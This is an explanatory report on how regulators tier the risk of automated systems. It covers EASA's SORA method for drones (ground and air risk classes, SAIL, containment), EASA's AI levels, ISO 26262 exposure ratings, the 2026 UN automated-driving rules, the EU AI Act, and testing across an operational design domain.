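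- Where aircraft mostly keep clear of each other by themselves, which is mainly in uncontrolled airspace, there should be fewer than one mid-air collision per 10 million flight hours.
- Where air traffic services keep aircraft apart, mainly in controlled airspace, the target is one mid-air collision per billion flight hours.

JARUS chose these values so that drones would pose no more risk to bystanders than manned aviation does. The targets leave out privacy, damage to critical infrastructure and collisions between two drones.

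### Ground risk

The operator first draws the flight on a map. The "flight geography" is where the drone normally flies, and the "contingency volume" around it leaves room to recover from a problem. Together they form the operational volume, the part of SORA that most resembles the boundary of an ODD. A ground risk buffer surrounds the volume's footprint and covers the land where the drone should come down if it leaves the volume.

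EASA gives a worked example for a fixed-wing drone with a 3 m wingspan, flying at 30 m/s up to a planned height of 100 m. The contingency volume raises the ceiling to about 150 m and extends 196 m sideways: 7 m for position and map errors, 30 m for a pilot's one-second reaction and 159 m for the turn back. The buffer has to be 2,990 m wide if the motor stops and the drone can glide 20 m for every metre of height, but 151 m is enough if the control surfaces lock in a position that prevents gliding. This design choice therefore determines whether a village 2 km from the planned flight affects the tier.

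The operator then finds the highest population density in this footprint and uses it to look up the intrinsic ground risk class, which is the class before any mitigation.

| Highest density (people per km²) | Up to 1 m and 25 m/s | Up to 3 m and 35 m/s | Up to 8 m and 75 m/s | Up to 20 m and 120 m/s | Up to 40 m and 200 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled ground area | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
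| Under 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Under 50 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Under 500 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Under 5,000 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Under 50,000 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Over 50,000 | 7 | 8 | Outside SORA | Outside SORA | Outside SORA |

A controlled ground area contains only people involved in the flight. The drone must fit both the size and speed limits of its column, so a 1 m drone that can reach 30 m/s belongs in the 3 m column. The speed used is the highest the designer allows, so an operator's promise to fly slower does not change the column at this step.

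The operator must classify the whole footprint by its most densely populated segment. If a 20 km delivery route crosses farmland for 19 km and a suburb for the last kilometre, the operator must use the suburb's density. An average over the route would hide the suburb, much as an average failure rate can hide poor performance in rain. The rule also gives the operator a reason to route around densely populated areas.

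### Mitigations and the upper limit

An operator can lower the class with mitigations, each worth one or two points. One point corresponds to roughly a tenfold reduction in risk. The operator gets a reduction for sheltering by flying where most people are indoors, and another for restricting the time and place of flight, for example by crossing a market square only when it is nearly empty. The class also drops by one point if the crew watches the ground and steers the drone around people, and by one point if the drone has a parachute or other device that makes an impact about 90% less dangerous.

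The size of the reduction depends on the mitigation's robustness, which is the lower of its integrity (how much it reduces the risk) and its assurance (how certain that reduction is). An excellent parachute with weak evidence behind it therefore counts as a weak mitigation. In general, at low assurance the applicant only declares compliance. At medium assurance the applicant also has supporting evidence, which it normally submits to the authority. At high assurance the authority, or a body it designates, verifies the claim.

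SORA does not cover a flight whose final ground risk class is above 7. The 3 m drone over an open-air crowd starts at class 8, and the operator cannot claim sheltering because the people have no roof over them. A suitable parachute lowers the class to 7, which keeps the operation within SORA. Otherwise the operator must change the plan or seek approval in the certified category.

### Air risk and the SAIL

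The air risk class runs from ARC-a, where manned aircraft are almost never present, to ARC-d, where encounters with them are most likely. It depends on altitude, on whether air traffic control manages the airspace, on nearby airports, and on whether the land below is urban or rural. Operators can lower the initial class. For example, keeping the drone in sight lowers it by one step, though not to ARC-a. Flights beyond the pilot's sight and without airspace observers need a way to detect and avoid other aircraft, and the requirements are stricter in higher classes.

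The two classes together give the SAIL:

| Air risk class | Ground class 1 or 2 | Ground class 3 | Ground class 4 | Ground class 5 | Ground class 6 | Ground class 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-a | I | II | III | IV | V | VI |
| ARC-b | II | II | III | IV | V | VI |
| ARC-c | IV | IV | IV | IV | V | VI |
| ARC-d | VI | VI | VI | VI | VI | VI |

The whole table follows one rule. Each ground class has a level of its own (I for classes 1 and 2, then one level more for each further class), and so does each air class (I, II, IV and VI). The SAIL is the higher of the two:

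SAIL = max(ground level, air level).

Reducing the smaller risk therefore does not change the tier. An operator in ARC-c who moves from farmland to an empty test site stays at SAIL IV. In ARC-d, the population below does not affect the tier, as long as the flight remains within SORA's scope.

### One drone in three places

Suppose an operator has a 15 kg fixed-wing drone with a 3 m wingspan and a top speed of 30 m/s. It will fly over a controlled test site, an area of small farms, and a suburb, and the air risk class is ARC-b throughout. *AltMoC Triggers for Enhanced Containment* takes the permitted rate of loss of control to be 10⁻ⁿ per flight hour at SAIL n. The design evidence follows EASA's *Explanatory Note to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025).

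| Place | Final ground class | SAIL | Permitted losses of control | Evidence about the design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled test site | 1 | II | 1 in 100 hours | Mostly declarations |
| Small farms, under 50 people per km² | 4 | III | 1 in 1,000 hours | Mostly declarations |
| Suburb, under 5,000 people per km² | 6 | V | 1 in 100,000 hours | Type certificate from EASA |
| Same suburb, with sheltering | 5 | IV | 1 in 10,000 hours | Design verification report from EASA |

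A type certificate is the formal design approval that manned aircraft also need. A design verification report is EASA's confirmation that the drone meets SORA's design requirements. An operator who moves the same drone from the farms to the suburb therefore needs full certification instead of the designer's own statements.

The last row applies the lowest grade of sheltering. The operator declares that the area consists mostly of buildings, that the drone will avoid large outdoor crowds and that it weighs less than 25 kg. The operator needs no further proof in advance. EASA justifies the reduction with a review of time-use studies, which found that people generally spend at most 10% of their time outdoors. That average is reasonable for a residential street, but far more people may be outside on a sunny Saturday, and SORA accepts this variation at the lowest grade. To get a second point of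 reduction, the operator must restrict the hours of flight and show that even more people are indoors.

ARC-b may be too lenient for the suburb, because SORA distinguishes urban from rural airspace. Changing the suburb to ARC-c would not change the SAIL in either of its rows. But a parachute that lowered the ground risk class by one more point would reduce the SAIL from IV to III only in ARC-b, because ARC-c requires at least SAIL IV.

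### The safety objectives

The SAIL determines how rigorously the operator must meet 17 operational safety objectives. These cover the operator's competence, the drone's design and maintenance, its radio link, crew training and fitness, human error, and weather. The table shows how many objectives apply at each level of robustness for the SAILs in the example.

| SAIL | Compliance not required | Low | Medium | High |
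|---|---|---|---|---|
| II | 6 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| III | 1 | 6 | 9 | 1 |
| IV | 0 | 0 | 13 | 4 |
| V | 0 | 0 | 2 | 15 |

For example, the objective on the operator's competence gets stricter as the SAIL rises. At SAIL II the operator needs checklists and procedures for maintenance and training, recorded in the operations manual. At SAIL III the authority audits the organisation before the first flight. From SAIL IV the operator needs a formal organisational approval, such as an air operator certificate.

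The objectives on weather are closer to an ordinary ODD. The designer must define the environmental conditions for safe flight, and the crew must check them before and during the flight. But rain and wind do not affect the tier. A drone that flies badly in gusts gets the same SAIL as a steady one of the same size and speed, and the operator must account for gusts when meeting the objectives.

### Why a riskier place permits fewer losses of control

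SORA treats an operation as either in control or out of control. Loss of control includes crashes, unplanned emergency terminations and flights out of the operational volume. What happens next depends largely on who is below. If λ is the rate of loss of control per hour, A the area within which a crash would be lethal and ρ the population density, a simplified estimate of deaths per flight hour is

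λ × A × ρ.

EASA gives a lethal area of 65 m² for the 3 m column. That area contains an average of 0.00325 people at 50 people per km², the limit for small farms, and 0.325 at 5,000 per km², the limit for the suburb. A crash in the suburb is 100 times as likely to kill someone, so a drone there is allowed to lose control only one-hundredth as often. The limits in the table differ by the same factor, since SAIL III permits one loss of control in 1,000 hours and SAIL V permits one in 100,000.

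At the higher levels, the regulator does not measure the rate of losing control directly, because once in 100,000 hours is about once in 11 years of continuous flight. EASA states that the SAIL "is not quantitative" and corresponds to a set of activities and evidence. At the lower levels, an operator can also support some claims with logged flight hours. SORA therefore assumes that an organisation which meets the objectives for SAIL V will build and fly a drone that loses control about 100 times less often than one at SAIL III. This assumption is an expert judgement, based on long experience with aircraft, about what good engineering practice achieves.

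### Containment and the area next door

SORA allows a drone over an empty test site to lose control once in 100 hours because nobody is underneath. That reasoning fails if the drone flies off towards a nearby town. SORA therefore adds containment requirements to keep the conditions the drone encounters within those approved.

The operator draws an adjacent area as wide as the drone can fly in three minutes at top speed, with a minimum of 5 km and a maximum of 35 km. For the example drone, this is 5.4 km. The operator uses the average population density for this area because a runaway drone could come down anywhere. An average is easier to manipulate than a maximum, so EASA tells operators not to add unneeded airspace just to change what lies in the adjacent area.

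Containment has to be stronger when the SAIL is lower. The following requirements are for a drone of up to 3 m when most people in the adjacent area are sheltered.

| What lies next door | SAIL I–II | SAIL III | SAIL IV | SAIL V–VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5,000 people per km², no crowd over 40,000 | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Under 50,000 people per km², no crowd over 40,000 | Medium | Low | Low | Low |
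| A crowd of 40,000 to 400,000 within 1 km | High | Medium | Low | Low |
| A crowd of more than 400,000 within 1 km | Not permitted | Not permitted | Medium | Low |

If an open-air football stadium with 60,000 spectators is 800 m from the test site, the SAIL II drone needs high containment on match days. The same drone with the evidence for SAIL V would need only low containment, because it should rarely lose control. If the table does not permit a flight, the operator can move it elsewhere or meet the requirements of a higher SAIL.

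For low containment, the drone must not leave its operational volume as often as once in 1,000 flight hours, or the designer must show that no single failure likely to occur in the drone's lifetime would make it leave. Medium containment also requires that no single failure can carry the drone beyond the ground risk buffer. A separate flight termination system, which ends the flight when the drone crosses the boundary, can meet this requirement. High containment lowers the permitted rate of leaving the volume to once in 10,000 hours and requires EASA to verify the design.

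### Coarse bands

Most of the density bands span a factor of ten, so a 3 m drone stays in class 5 as the population below it rises from 51 to 499 people per km². At 501 it moves to class 6, and in ARC-b the operator then needs a type certificate instead of a design verification report.

At SAIL V and 5,000 people per km², the top of the band, the simplified estimate is 10⁻⁵ × 0.325 deaths per flight hour, or 3.25 per million flight hours, more than three times the target. At 500 people per km², the bottom of the band, it is 0.325 per million. The estimate equals the target at about 1,540 people per km², so the tables meet the target in the lower part of the band and miss it in the upper part. The death rates at the top and bottom of the band are the same for small farms at SAIL III, where the band runs from 5 to 50 people per km².

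Other parts of the method partly offset this. A route rarely stays over its densest segment, and many drones are smaller than the limit of their column. According to an EASA guideline, the standard lethal-area model also assumes a fixed-wing aircraft's impact, which affects more ground than other kinds of crash, so it may overstate the risk from a multirotor. Operators who think their class is too high may calculate their own lethal area, but those whose drones constantly fly near the top of a band have no reason to, and regulators would do well to look at them more closely.

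### Population maps

The accuracy of the ground risk class depends on the population density figure used to calculate it. Census maps record where people live, and EASA warns that they typically show commercial, industrial and recreational areas as unpopulated even when these fill up during the day. A drone flying over a retail park at noon could therefore get the same class as one flying over an empty field. Authorities can correct for this by assigning such places a high density. An operator who shows that the area is nearly empty at the time of flight may then receive a larger reduction in the ground risk class than usual.

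The size of the map's grid squares also affects the tier. EASA suggests 200 m squares for flights up to 152 m high and 1 km squares for flights up to 762 m. If 400 people gather in a 200 m square surrounded by empty fields, the 200 m grid gives a density of 10,000 people per km², which puts the 3 m drone in class 7. The 1 km grid gives 400 people per km², which puts it in class 5. In ARC-b, those classes lead to SAIL VI and SAIL IV. A drone that fails at a greater height can fall over a wider area, which is a reason to average more broadly, but doing so doesn't reduce the harm if the drone hits the crowd.

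Operators who find errors in the official map may submit better data. They benefit from correcting a density that is too high but lose from correcting one that is too low, so the authority cannot rely on them to find the second kind of error.

### Qualitative air risk

The air risk classes have less quantitative support than the ground risk classes. The ground tables come with a published mathematical model, but when JARUS released version 2.5, it said the corresponding annex on the theory of air risk was still "in preparation". The targets for mid-air collisions are precise numbers, while the classes only describe in words how often a drone is likely to meet a manned aircraft, so an operator cannot calculate whether a flight in ARC-c will stay below one collision in 10 million hours.

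The categories behind the classes also describe typical airspace in the United States and Europe, according to JARUS's *Annex I* (2024). They may fit poorly where small aircraft fly at unusual heights or without transponders. Even in Europe, an air show or a firefighting operation can bring many aircraft into normally quiet airspace. EASA acknowledges that local circumstances can make the assumed traffic density wrong. It allows authorities to raise the class, or to replace it with a map based on a study of the actual airspace. With such a map, the air class would depend on data about the specific place, much as the ground class does.

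### Learned and programmed components

JARUS designed SORA to apply to "all levels of automation". EASA's edition omits that line, but notes that some drones may fly without allowing a remote pilot to intervene. The SAIL depends on size, speed, population and airspace, not on how the drone makes decisions, so a drone steered by a neural network gets the same tier as one steered by conventional code.

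Any distinction would therefore have to come from the safety objectives, and those on the drone's design have no separate requirements for learned components. The closest provision is a note for SAIL II about novel or complex features with which the designer has very limited experience. The designer must then show, in a short written justification with functional diagrams, that the systems minimise hazards if a probable failure occurs. A neural network could well trigger this note, but so could a conventional part with an unusual design, such as a rotor. The diagrams would show what the network is connected to, but little about which images it misreads.

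At SAIL V and VI, software whose development errors could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic failure must follow an industry standard or another method that EASA accepts. This rule covers learned software in principle, but how that software is assured depends on the standard the designer uses. Standards written for conventional code rely on engineers being able to trace each requirement to a part of the program. Any specific limit on learned components has to come from EASA's separate guidance on machine learning.

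SORA's definition of failure also fits learned components badly. In the containment requirements, a failure means that a part "can no longer function as intended", and EASA adds that errors may cause failures but are not failures themselves. A neural network could mistake a flooded field for a runway while all the hardware works and the software runs exactly as the designer built it. An analysis of what happens when each part breaks could miss this mistake.

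Automation can even remove a requirement. One objective calls for automatic protection against pilot commands that would take the drone beyond its safe speed or structural load. It does not apply if the operator shows that no remote pilot is in the loop. The exemption is logical, but a learned controller can also issue unsafe commands. The designer then has to address that risk under the general objective on system safety, which requires no evidence at SAIL I and, apart from the note on novel features, none at SAIL II.

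A learned component could also help lower the tier. The ground-observation mitigation allows cameras on the drone if they make it possible to detect bystanders reliably. If a neural network does the detecting, a one-point reduction and perhaps a lower SAIL depend on its performance. SORA leaves the assurance criteria for such technical means to the national authority, so two countries could require very different evidence for the same detector.

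Place of flight is a good measure of how many people a failure could hurt, but a poor one of how likely a learned component is to fail. A network trained mostly on suburban images may choose emergency landing sites well in a suburb and badly among ploughed fields. SORA would require the least evidence over the fields, where the network is weakest. This may still be acceptable for harm to bystanders, since few people are there. But good records over farmland and over a suburb are evidence about two different tasks. EASA allows an operator with enough trouble-free flying to move to a more populated area, but only after showing that the new area brings no new hazards or that tests or analysis have dealt with them. For a learned component, the change in camera images should count as such a hazard.

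Containment depends less on how the drone makes decisions. A flight termination system with its own position sensor and conventional logic can end the flight at the boundary, whatever the neural network does. This protects the neighbouring town, but not someone beneath the drone inside the operational volume.

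## How aviation, road and product rules combine operating conditions with other grounds for tiers

Outside drone regulation, the place of operation rarely sets the tier so directly. Aviation authorities, carmakers and EU lawmakers start from how much harm a failure could do, how much authority the machine has, or what people use it for. The effect of operating conditions on the tier then varies widely. A carmaker can sometimes lower the integrity level required of the brakes by narrowing the ODD, but recruitment software stays in the same legal category however narrow its operating conditions are.

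### Authority and criticality in aviation

EASA classifies an AI-based system by its AI level, which describes how much authority the system has, and its assurance level, which describes how critical it is for safety. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, lists the AI levels in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article for the aviation training industry. The table applies them to a hypothetical camera system that helps pilots land.

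| AI level | Role of the system | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Assists a person | Outlines the runway on a display |
| 1B | Supports a person's decision | Recommends abandoning an unstable approach |
| 2A | Cooperates with a person | Flies the approach that the pilot has chosen |
| 2B | Collaborates with a person | Adjusts the approach itself while the pilot supervises |
| 3A | Decides and acts, but a person can override it | Lands the aircraft and alerts a pilot if it has trouble |
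| 3B | Decides and acts, and nobody can override it | Lands an aircraft with no pilot in contact |

EASA also has a Level 0 for systems that gather and analyse information but have no direct contact with an end user and no link to a decision.

The assurance level comes from the aircraft's ordinary safety assessment. For airborne equipment, the levels run from A to D, matching the four classes of failure condition from catastrophic to minor.

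In its 2024 concept paper, which covers AI Levels 1 and 2, EASA adjusts the list of objectives by both AI level and assurance level. The AI level mainly affects which objectives apply. For instance, a Level 2 system has to meet objectives on how it shares tasks and authority with the crew, which are irrelevant to a simple runway display. The assurance level affects how strictly the objectives apply. At higher assurance levels, someone independent of the developer must confirm that the applicant has met certain objectives, while at lower ones EASA leaves some objectives to the applicant's discretion.

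The concept paper also limited how critical a learned component could be. EASA did not expect to accept learned components at levels A or B, or at the two highest software levels in air traffic management, until it had more experience with the technology. It ruled out lowering the level of individual items inside a learned constituent, which engineers can sometimes do in conventional equipment when independent parts back each other up. A designer could still use a neural network in a highly critical function, but only if separate conventional equipment caught its errors and met the higher level itself.

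The ODD appears in neither scale, but it can change the assurance level indirectly. Suppose the runway display has an ODD limited to visibility of at least 5 km. If it outlines a taxiway by mistake, the pilots can see the real runway, and the safety assessment might treat the error as minor. In thick fog, the same error could lead to a crash. The system would be at Level 1A in both cases, but it would need level D in clear weather and perhaps level A in fog, which is above the ceiling. With the visibility limit, the display can therefore be approved, provided that pilots stop relying on it when visibility drops below 5 km.

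### EASA's proposals of 2025 and 2026

EASA began turning this guidance into formal rules on 10 November 2025 with Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI across all aviation sectors. EASA told Halldale that the proposal classifies systems by their authority and uses safety impact as an additional criterion, so it keeps both scales. It also keeps a limit on criticality, at least initially. The proposal rules out learning during operation for safety-related systems. Developers would have to retrain a model offline and introduce the new version through a controlled change process, so that the evidence still applies to the model in service.

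These specifications are generic, and a second notice is meant to connect them to the existing rules for aircraft, air traffic management and other sectors. On 3 June 2026, EASA published a proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper as a further step towards consolidated guidance and later rules. According to Mitchell, EASA expects no Level 2 or 3A AI system to be approved before 2035, and expects the first Level 3B approval in 2050.

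The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants a stricter limit on authority. It told Halldale that humans must remain the only decision-makers and warned against giving AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical settings. Such a limit wouldn't replace the ceiling on criticality, because in the fog example the pilots make every decision but have no independent way to check the outline they rely on.

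### How carmakers calculate exposure

Carmakers use ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, to assign an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) to each hazard. Engineers consider a malfunction in a particular driving situation and rate three things:

- Severity runs from S1 (light or moderate injuries) to S3 (injuries that are probably fatal).
- Exposure measures how common the situation is. E2 means less than 1% of operating time, E3 means 1–10% and E4 means more than 10%. E1 is for very rare situations.
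- Controllability runs from C1, where almost anyone involved could avoid the harm, to C3, where fewer than 90% of people could.

The standard combines the ratings in a table that gives the same result as adding them. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, the most demanding level, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Lower totals require only ordinary quality management. Severity and exposure therefore count equally, and the degree of automation affects the total through the controllability rating. A driverless shuttle usually gets a controllability rating of C3 because nobody on board can correct a mistake.

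Operating conditions affect the rating through exposure. Suppose a fault in the shuttle's brake controller makes the wheels on one side brake harder than those on the other. On a dry road the shuttle pulls sideways and may cause light injuries (S1, E4, C3), which gives ASIL B. On ice it may spin into oncoming traffic (S3, C3). If the shuttle spends 100 of its 2,000 operating hours a year on icy roads, its exposure to ice is 5%, or E3, which brings the total to 9 and gives ASIL C. Engineers must design for the higher rating.

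Now the manufacturer excludes ice from the ODD, and the operator cancels the service whenever the road authority warns of frost. The warnings miss some ice, so the shuttle still spends 10 hours a year on it, or 0.5% of its time. This lowers the exposure rating to E2 and the icy-road hazard to ASIL B. Claiming that the shuttle never drives on ice would not lower its highest ASIL further, because the dry-road hazard requires ASIL B anyway.

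That reduction is legitimate only if the operator's cancellations keep the shuttle off the ice. The 10 hours must come from records of the conditions the shuttle encountered, because it can still meet ice that its ODD excludes. The measure that keeps it off the ice must also be independent of the equipment under analysis. ISO 26262 requires engineers to rate hazards as if the item's own safety mechanisms were absent, so the manufacturer could not use an ice detector inside the driving system to justify the lower class. It could use the operator's cancellations, which don't depend on the vehicle's software.

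The standard has a second scale based on how often the shuttle encounters ice, which matters more than the duration of each encounter if the brake fault may stay hidden until then. Ten hours on ice spread over 20 mornings would count as at least monthly, which is E3 again, so the hazard would return to ASIL C.

Engineers could also lower the exposure rating by dividing operating conditions more finely. Wet roads that account for 12% of driving time are rated E4, but if they are split into 13 rainfall bands with equal driving time, each band accounts for about 0.9% and would be rated E2. The standard prohibits defining situations in so much detail that the integrity level is inappropriately lowered. A developer who tests with micro-ODDs therefore has to recombine them before rating exposure.

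A narrower ODD can raise the ASIL. If the shuttle spends 100 of its 2,000 hours in hospital grounds, where patients often cross in front of it, its exposure to that situation is 5%. If the manufacturer then restricts it to the hospital grounds, exposure becomes 100%, and a brake failure there, rated S3 and C3, moves from ASIL C to ASIL D.

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions. Like SORA's definition of failure, it does not cover a neural network that misinterprets a scene while every part works. Carmakers address such performance limits through a companion standard, ISO 21448, which has no integrity levels. A learned component therefore gets an ASIL based on the harm that faults could cause, while evidence about its perception errors comes from a separate analysis that assigns no tier.

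### The 2026 UN rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body in Geneva, adopted rules for automated driving in two legal forms. One is a Global Technical Regulation, document ECE/TRANS/WP.29/2026/139, which countries can build into their own vehicle law. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a page on a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists twelve parties in favour, including the United States, China, the EU and Japan, and three abstentions.

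The other is UN Regulation No. 185, which has the same technical content and lets participating countries recognise each other's approvals. It is not yet in force. According to a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, it counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the parties object. An official of the forum's working party told AFP that the organisation expected it to take effect in January 2027 (CTV News, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*).

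The rules have no assurance tiers. Every automated driving system must be free of unreasonable risk within its ODD, and the ODD determines what the manufacturer has to prove. According to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley's analysis of the draft, the manufacturer must describe geographic limits, road types and conditions, speed limits, weather, lighting, and other road users and traffic. The safety case must also address dependencies between conditions. A proposed clarification in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) specifies that dependencies can hold between particular values as well as between attributes, as in the delivery vehicle's speed limit for heavy rain.

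The manufacturer must then have a safety management system that covers the vehicle's whole life and passes regular audits. It must test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and show that the simulations are credible. Its safety case must support its claims with arguments and evidence. After approval, it must monitor the vehicles and report safety-relevant events. Japan's representative explained that the rules rely on these elements more than on strict pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

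As a result, the rules set no maximum failure rate. They require driving at least as safe as that of a "competent and careful human driver". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the American car industry's trade body, objects that nobody can yet measure this baseline and would rather rely on the absence of unreasonable risk, which has no number attached either. Because the rules leave the target τ open, two authorities could approve different ODDs for the same vehicle on the same test results.

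The Alliance for Automotive Innovation also wants regulators to scale validation by risk and to recognise how much ODDs differ, which would bring the rules closer to a tiered system. A shuttle on a fenced campus and a city taxi currently face the same list of duties, although the shuttle's manufacturer has far fewer situations to cover. The Alliance argues that manufacturers already have a strong reason to define ODDs precisely, since a loose definition means more validation. But a loose definition leads to more validation only if an assessor notices the gaps. If neither the manufacturer nor the assessor thinks of ice, an ODD that omits it needs less validation than one that includes it.

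### At the boundary, and beyond it

The requirements at the edge of the ODD depend on the type of feature. *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, distinguishes features that need a "fallback user", a person ready to take over, from features that do not. Before handing over control, the system must check that this person is available. If nobody responds, the vehicle must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", the UN's name for what SAE calls a minimal risk condition. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation notes that the draft required continuous checks that the person was awake and correctly seated, but did not define either term well enough for consistent use. Passing this check does not make a handover safe, because an awake, upright person may still be absorbed in a film.

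Under the draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), a manufacturer that wants to extend the area of operation might not need to change the ODD if the new area is within it and the manufacturer has considered the conditions there. If traffic laws or behaviour differ from those it planned for, it would have to amend the safety case. This is a compromise between HORIBA MIRA's demand for a named route and a single approval that allows deployment anywhere. The manufacturer would identify the eye hospital only if someone there examined the new streets closely enough.

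The evidence may also differ between countries. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that authorities can choose whether to run their own confirmatory tests, and that signatories to the global regulation decide how much of it to adopt. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its regulations. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, whereas European authorities approve a vehicle type before sale, so the same safety case could be a condition of sale in Europe and a voluntary benchmark in the United States.

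### Proof after approval

The EU already had type-approval rules for driverless vehicles in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022). It amended them in 2026 to widen their scope and bring their definitions closer to the UN's. Eriksson (2026) argues in *A Laboratory on the Road* that regulators adopted this approach because they cannot fully inspect an automated vehicle's behaviour or verify it in a laboratory. They use the ODD to limit where the vehicle drives itself, and test its overall behaviour in traffic scenarios without examining how each component works. They also rely on road tests and surveillance after the vehicle reaches the market.

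Eriksson argues that this last change removes the boundary between testing and deployment. Approval never resolves the uncertainty about safety, and regulators and manufacturers keep adjusting the rules and the technology afterwards, which in Eriksson's view makes the public subjects in a continuing experiment.

Testing before approval is likely to miss some rare failures. Suppose a system has an average of one dangerous failure per 10 million km, and the manufacturer drives it 1 million km before approval. The chance of seeing no such failure is about 90%. After approval, 200 vehicles that each drive 50,000 km a year cover 10 million km, and the chance of at least one failure is about 63%. A year of use will therefore probably expose a failure that the tests missed, but it puts bystanders at risk. A regulator can limit that risk by first approving a small ODD, such as quiet streets in daylight,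 and allowing busier conditions as evidence accumulates. This works best if the early conditions expose the same weaknesses as the later ones.

Evidence gathered after approval also depends on which events are reported to the regulator. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation complains that the UN draft's threshold of "medical attention" could cover someone who buys a bandage at a pharmacy, and that a minor collision could make a vehicle need towing by breaking a sensor. Too many trivial reports would make the useful ones hard to find, but regulators who count only serious injuries would learn little from the near misses that reveal a weakness before anyone is hurt.

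### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act covers products and services beyond transport, and its tiers depend mainly on what a system is for. The Act prohibits a few practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and imposes detailed duties on high-risk systems. It requires disclosure for some other systems, such as chatbots, and places no specific duties on most others.

Under the EU AI Act, a system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an independent assessment under listed EU product laws, as many medical devices do. It can also be high-risk because its purpose falls in a listed area, such as recruitment, education, credit scoring or border control. The Act exempts some systems in these areas that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks. Its rules for general-purpose models depend on other factors, including the models' capabilities.

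The EU AI Act's high-risk requirements apply to aircraft and road vehicles mainly through sector laws, which EU institutions must write with those requirements in mind. EASA wrote NPA 2025-07 in response to those requirements. A neural network in a cockpit therefore has to satisfy aviation rules shaped by the Act, but its manufacturer doesn't also go through the Act's general approval procedure.

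The Act defines intended purpose as the use for which the provider intends a system, including the specific context and conditions of use. The provider states it in the instructions, technical documentation and sales material. The intended purpose and the ODD can vary independently. For example, a program that ranks job applicants might have an ODD that covers typed English CVs, up to five pages long, for retail jobs. If the provider limits it to two-page CVs, it may make fewer mistakes, but it remains high-risk because it still ranks applicants. If the provider sells the same program, with the same limits on documents, to sort a company's own training manuals, it would normally no longer be high-risk.

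A provider can write detailed operating conditions into the intended purpose, since the definition of that term includes conditions of use. These conditions then affect the evidence, because training and test data for a high-risk system must take account of the geographical, behavioural and functional setting in which people will use it, much as an ODD guides the choice of data in aviation. But the provider of a high-risk system must also consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", so it can't dismiss handwritten CVs as outside the domain if it knows that recruiters will scan them. A recruiter who gives a high-risk purpose to a system that was not high-risk legally becomes its provider and takes on all of a provider's duties.

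The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Under its original text, the duties for high-risk systems start on 2 August 2026 for systems in the listed areas and on 2 August 2027 for those that fall under product laws. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so providers should check the amended text before relying on the original dates.

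| Regime | What sets the tier | What the ODD does | Different treatment of learned components |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA's AI framework | Authority of the system and criticality of its failures | Guides the data and limits the approval; can change criticality | Yes: learning assurance, a ceiling on criticality and no learning in operation |
| ISO 26262 | Severity, exposure and controllability | Can lower or raise exposure | No separate integrity levels; mistakes without a malfunction fall under ISO 21448 |
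| UN rules on automated driving | No assurance tiers; some duties depend on whether a feature needs a fallback user | Sets what the safety case must cover and where the feature may operate | No |
| EU type approval of driverless vehicles | No assurance tiers | Limits where the vehicle may drive itself | No: tests address the behaviour of the whole vehicle |
| EU AI Act | Intended purpose and area of use, or the product law that applies | No formal role, but the provider can include it in the intended purpose | Partly: ordinary software is outside the Act, and high-risk systems trained on data must meet data requirements |

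## Testing whether a system performs acceptably throughout its declared domain

An approval limited to an ODD protects people only if the system fails rarely enough throughout that ODD. The assumption is that the ODD lies inside the region of acceptable performance (D ⊆ R). Developers support this assumption mainly with tests, but an ODD includes far more situations than anyone can test. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how they chose the tests and on their reasons for expecting the results to hold elsewhere in the ODD.

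### Complete and representative data

EASA names the completeness and representativeness of data among the main challenges of machine learning in aviation. A data set is complete if it contains every kind of condition in the ODD, and representative if each kind appears as often as it does in use. Suppose a vehicle drives in snow for 1% of its hours. A data set split equally between dry roads, rain and snow is complete at that level of detail, but it is not representative, because the share of snow is about 33 times too high.

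*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) shows how the mix of test cases affects measured accuracy. A hypothetical classifier recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, and one who reverses the numbers measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy there would be 90.7%. Either tester could have reached that figure by weighting the cat and dog results to match Germany's ratio.

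Weighting cannot make up for a condition with no data. Developers usually split one collection of data into training and test sets. Wiesbrock and Großmann (2024), in *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems*, point out that testing on part of the same collection does not expose faults caused by gaps in it. If nobody recorded snow, for example, the system is neither trained nor tested on snow. They want testers to describe the ODD and choose the test data independently of the people who trained the model.

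Random collection also fills gaps slowly. A condition that occurs in one journey in 100,000 has a 37% chance of being absent from 100,000 randomly chosen journeys. The developer would need about 300,000 journeys to have a 95% chance of recording it at least once. Seeking out rare conditions and then giving them less weight when calculating an average is usually cheaper.

### Millions of cells

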